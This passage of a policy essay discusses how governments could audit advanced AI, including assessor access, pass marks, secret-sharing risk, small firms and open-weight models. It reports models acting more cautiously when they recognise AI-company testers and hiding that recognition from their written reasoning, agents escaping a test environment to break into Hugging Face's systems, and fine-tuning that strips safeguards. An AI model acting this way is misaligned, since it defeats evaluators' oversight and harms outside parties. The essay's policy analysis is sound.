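AI safety has few tests as clear as checking whether a firewall blocks unwanted traffic, and Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing advanced AI. A model's answers can also depend on who is testing it. Krywko describes experiments by the research lab Transluce in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person, which makes the change harder to detect.

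Assessors may not get to run the tests they want. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

Tests for dangerous behavior are still so unsettled that a strict pass mark could exclude a safe developer and admit a dangerous one. Pass marks make more sense for protecting a model from theft, where assessors can use established security checks. For dangerous behavior, the government should first require developers to run the tests and hand over the results, then add a pass mark once different assessors reach the same conclusions about the same model.

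Another difference between classified cooperation and cloud approval is that every company that receives a secret might leak it, while FedRAMP can certify a thousand services without exposing any data. If each company independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five companies and about 39 percent with 50. The government therefore can't widen competition by giving secrets to everyone who qualifies. It could still vet small developers early and give them unclassified products of the cooperation, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions about nuclear weapons without revealing why they are dangerous.

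Few small firms train the most capable models, so a condition graded by capability would place its heaviest duties mostly on large companies. A typical small firm builds on a model that somebody else trained. If Larkfield added a chatbot for mechanics, it should be able to rely on the model developer's assessment, much as hosted software relies on the host's FedRAMP Certification. It should have to answer only for what it changed.

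A small team can download a powerful open-weight model and train it further until its safeguards no longer work. Brundage and colleagues say that their proposals don't directly address open-weight models or the firms that modify them. The safety condition should require a new test when further training could have weakened a safeguard, even if the firm that did the training has only 20 employees.
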